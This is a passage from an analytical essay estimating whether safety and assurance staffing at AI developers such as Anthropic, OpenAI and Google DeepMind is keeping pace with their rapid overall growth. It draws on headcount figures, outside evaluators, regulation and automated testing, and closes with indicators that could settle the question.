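Anthropic has grown even faster. Pasricha put its staff at 85 at the start of the same year and 300 towards the end. EconoTimes, citing the company's share prospectus, reported about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Anthropic's staff roughly tripled every year over the whole period, so its safety staff would have had to triple every year to remain the same share of the total.

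The longest data series on safety staff is in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. A curve fitted to that data shows the number of full-time-equivalent technical safety staff across the whole field growing by 21% a year since 2010.

| Group | Period | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety FTEs, whole field (fitted curve) | 2010 to 2025 | | 21% a year |
| Technical safety FTEs, whole field (two separate estimates) | 2022 to 2025 | 300 to 600 | 26% a year |
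| Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | 2023 | | 39% |
| Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | January to August 2024 | | 37% in under eight months |
| All OpenAI staff | 2021 to 2025 | 300 to 3,000 | 78% a year |
| All Anthropic staff | Early to late 2023 (probable year) | 85 to 300 | 253% in under a year |
| All Anthropic staff | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 169% a year |

Every safety rate in the table, even Google DeepMind's for 2024, which would be about 65% over a full year, is lower than every companywide rate. However, this may not mean that safety is falling behind everywhere.

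### Why 21% and 78% are a bad pair

Putting McAleese's 21% and OpenAI's 78% into the formula gives 1.21/1.78, or 0.68. The safety share would fall by about a third every year, and a company that started with 10% would have 2.1% after four years.

If 5% of OpenAI's 3,000 employees worked on safety in 2025, running the same calculation backwards implies that about 70 of its 300 employees, or 23%, did so in 2021. That seems too high. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the seven people who founded Anthropic that year had left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough.

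The 21% growth rate doesn't apply to any single company, because McAleese assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff. The data therefore show no growth in OpenAI's safety staff. All the growth comes from new organisations, and the rate mostly reflects how often they were founded and how large they have since become.

A different problem with the 78% figure is that total staff includes salespeople, accountants and customer support. Suppose a developer has 50 safety staff, 450 capabilities staff and 500 others. A year later, the first two groups have doubled to 100 and 900, and the third has tripled to 1,500. The safety share has fallen from 5% to 4%, but there is still one safety employee for every nine in capabilities. Anthropic's job adverts have shifted towards sales, so some fall in its safety share would not be surprising.

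In a comment on McAleese's analysis, a reader used another set of estimates to suggest that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30% to 40% a year. With the number of safety researchers growing by 21% a year, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by 7% to 14% a year instead of by a third. This comparison is fairer because it compares one field with another, but the capabilities rate is the commenter's guess and the safety rate still has the flaw described above.

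A company's starting point also affects how its safety share changes. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, as Nolan notes, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. If half of its 85 employees had worked on safety in early 2023, keeping that share would have required 2,650 safety staff by September 2026, more than four times the number of technical safety FTEs McAleese found in the entire field. Anthropic's safety share almost had to fall once the company hired people to sell and support its models, whatever its leaders thought about safety.

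### Growth rates from inside one company

Google DeepMind provides the best figures from a single developer for growth in safety staff. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the team, which grew by 39% and 37% in two successive years. When a reader asked how big the team was, one of the three replied under the post that anywhere between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. Dividing that range by the two years' growth gives 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

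The same reply says the growth rates use one "specific but arbitrary" boundary, though the author expected other boundaries to give similar rates. It also says the count leaves out people who work on the safety of present-day models. The rates therefore describe a fairly narrow group, much like the one McAleese tried to count. McAleese's figure of 30 for Google DeepMind in 2025 is at the bottom of the range the team gave a year earlier. Another year of growth at 39% would have taken the team to between 42 and 70 people, so McAleese's figure was probably too low.

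Alphabet doesn't report Google DeepMind's total staff separately, so the team's share of it can't be calculated. That share rose in 2023 only if the total grew by less than 39%. Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research group in April that year. If the merger had doubled the total, the team's share would have fallen by about 30% without anybody leaving safety work. Even a published total would need adjusting for the merger to make the comparison meaningful.

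The team has kept recruiting since then. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* announced a first round focused on engineers and a later one split more evenly between engineers and scientists. By July 2026 the team was advertising several roles again. *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring* describes them all as "member of technical staff", the same vague title that makes safety staff hard to find on networking sites.

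Anthropic's total headcount is known, but its safety headcount isn't. Total staff grew 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. A safety group of 40, the number McAleese listed for the company, would have had to grow to about 226 over that period to keep its share of staff. Anthropic could show whether its safety staffing kept pace by publishing its safety headcount for both dates.

OpenAI is the only developer for which there is good evidence that safety staffing fell. Kokotajlo estimates that its AGI safety researchers went from about 30 to about 16 in 2024, a drop of nearly half. The company as a whole kept growing, so their share of its staff must have fallen even further. But this was one group over a few months, and nobody has published two counts of OpenAI's wider safety staff that use the same definition.

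### Has assurance grown separately from safety research?

All the safety growth rates so far describe safety research, or a mixture of research and assurance, so assurance alone could be growing at a very different rate. Suppose a developer goes from 30 safety researchers and 10 evaluators to 35 researchers and 25 evaluators in two years, while its total staff doubles. Its safety staff as a whole grows by 50%, so their share of the company falls by a quarter. The number of evaluators grows by 150%, so their share rises by a quarter. The company's safety share has shrunk, even though it is doing more to check its models.

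Something like this may have happened at Google DeepMind. In 2024, Shah and colleagues described their team as two groups, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. *Google Deepmind*, a profile in an outside review of AI safety research, lists seven safety teams at the company. One of them, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, handles evaluations, threat models (accounts of how a model could cause harm) and the company's safety framework. Another, Loss of Control, also runs alignment evaluations. Having more teams doesn't prove the company has more safety staff, but risk assessment now has its own team.

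The balance of the work may also have shifted. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that their team now focused more on "landing things in production", meaning in the systems Google uses. Some of that work will be safeguards and monitoring, which can produce safety evidence, and some will be neither research nor assurance. The same people could have moved between these kinds of work without any change in headcount.

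Anthropic's organisation makes the split harder to see because, according to its *Alignment* page, a single team both trains Claude to be honest and harmless and tests whether it is. In October 2026 the team published an investigation of unintended actions by Claude, which is assurance work. Anthropic's proposals for measuring AI development also mention its "internal risk assessment teams", but it is unknown how many people they employ or whether any of them also belong to the alignment team.

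The clearest growth in assurance is outside the developers, where there were hardly any specialist evaluation organisations in 2022 and there are now several. McAleese's list has three organisations whose main work is evaluation: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. All three date from 2023, and together they have 100 FTEs, about two fifths of the 243 FTEs at listed organisations founded after 2022. The dates exaggerate how sudden the growth was, because METR began as a project inside an older nonprofit.

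Outside assurance work also takes up employees' time at the companies. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview employees for an assessment in the autumn of 2026, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Someone at Anthropic had to prepare the data, answer questions and decide what to redact. This is assurance work, but a count of safety staff would probably miss it. METR takes no payment for such work, so the assessment wouldn't show up in Anthropic's spending on outside testers either.

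### New duties and automated testing

Developers also have more recurring documents to produce. Anthropic plans to publish a report like its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) every year, with commentary from the independent trust that helps choose its board. The 2026 report assesses the company against five goals, two of which concern AI safety. The others cover subjects such as democracy and prosperity, so only part of the effort behind the report is assurance. Anthropic has also taken on risk reports and embedded outside evaluators, which are closer to the definition of assurance work.

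Longer system cards (the documents that accompany new models) would be weaker evidence. A company can add 50 pages by testing for more dangers or by having an AI model write up the same tests at greater length. The number of separate evaluations, and how many of them a person checked, would be a better measure than page count.

New laws add work that a company can't easily drop. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that signs the EU Code must give its framework to the AI Office. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028. Each of these duties probably requires a few more lawyers, risk managers and record-keepers.

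But legal duties don't grow in proportion to a company's size. If the new rules created ten full-time jobs at a developer, those jobs would be 1% of a workforce of 1,000 but about 0.2% of a workforce of 5,300. At Anthropic's rate of growth, the number of jobs a law creates would have to triple each year to keep compliance staff at a constant share. Regulation can therefore increase assurance work every year while the share of employees doing it falls.

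Some of the growth in testing comes from automation rather than added staff. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties that tested its biological weapons filters between April and September. If the result holds up, a few engineers have added the testing capacity of hundreds of people. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covered only one kind of filter.

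### Weaker promises and more to check

Some of the changes in 2026 went against assurance. Reviewers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the panel as calling this "moving the goalposts". It also notes that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views are a reason to read the revised frameworks directly, though the changes are visible in them.

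A weaker pause commitment reduces what depends on evaluators' work, even if their number stays the same. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold needs people who can establish whether a model has reached it, and their finding can hold up a release. Without that promise, the same people may run the same tests with less effect. The company might also cut the team later, since fewer decisions would depend on its results.

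Stelling and colleagues found little sign of independent checking in the frameworks they studied. Nine of the twelve developers scored 0% on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored 0% on internal audit. Anthropic committed to outside compliance reviews about once a year, but these covered only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. The scores come from a single round, so they show a low starting point but not whether developers have improved since. Meta, for example, has since created a Director of Alignment and Risk.

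All twelve developers also scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, the company could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted extensively. But METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Outsiders can see that the assessment happened and that METR saw more than it could publish, which is better than undisclosed redactions.

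The amount of work to check is growing too. Anthropic is improving its models faster than before, and Wilmers and colleagues found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. If assurance staff don't grow as fast as this work, each evaluation or agent transcript gets less of their time. That decline would not show up in the safety share, which might even have risen.

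Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to share the concern. In an essay on 12 September, he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He can see staffing figures and internal test results that outsiders can't. His company would benefit if its competitors slowed down, but with a public share sale approaching, it would be odd for him to invent a claim that safety measures are behind.

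Rapid hiring may also weaken informal checking. Engineers who worry about a model's behaviour may catch problems that no evaluator was looking for, and a company can lose some of this checking even if everyone on its safety teams stays. At least 82% of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic says it remains true to its founding vision.

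### What should the next figures show?

The evidence is consistent with two readings. One is that assurance is falling behind because companies hire and build faster than they add people to check the results, and have weakened the promises that gave those people influence. The other is that assurance is growing in forms that staff counts miss, such as outside evaluators, automated tests, and compliance work done by people without "safety" in their titles.

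Under both readings, safety staff will continue to shrink as a share of all staff at the fastest-growing developers. Another fall in that share would therefore not help to choose between the readings, though other figures could.

| Next figure | If assurance is falling behind | If it is growing in forms the counts miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute (6% in July 2026) | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
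| Assurance adverts compared with research and engineering adverts | Fall | Hold steady, with more for compliance, risk reporting and audit |
| SaferAI's scores for risk officers and internal audit | Stay close to zero | Rise before the Illinois audits begin |
| Outside assessments of developers | Stay rare and heavily redacted | Become regular, with more evidence published |

The compute figure could come first, since Anthropic has proposed measuring it for the public. In the same July week, research carried out mainly by AI used about 12% of the company's research compute, twice safety's share of 6%, according to EconoTimes. If the share for AI-led research grows and safety's doesn't, that would support the first reading. A rise in safety's share would be harder to interpret. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together, and safety's share could then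 rise simply because the company was training fewer models. Figures from two single weeks could also differ by chance.

Companies could raise their SaferAI scores just by rewording their safety frameworks, and job adverts don't show when people move between teams. Outside assessments might be the best test, because evaluators who return to a developer such as Anthropic can say whether it has more or fewer people checking its models than before, even if it redacts the number.

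The second reading is also harder to disprove, because its supporters can always suggest another place where the missing work might be. It needs at least one result that would count against it. A reasonable one would be if a developer's own records showed assurance hours, including those of contractors and compliance staff, growing more slowly than research and engineering hours for two years in a row. The first reading would be wrong about any developer whose records showed the opposite, even if safety staff had become a smaller share of the company.
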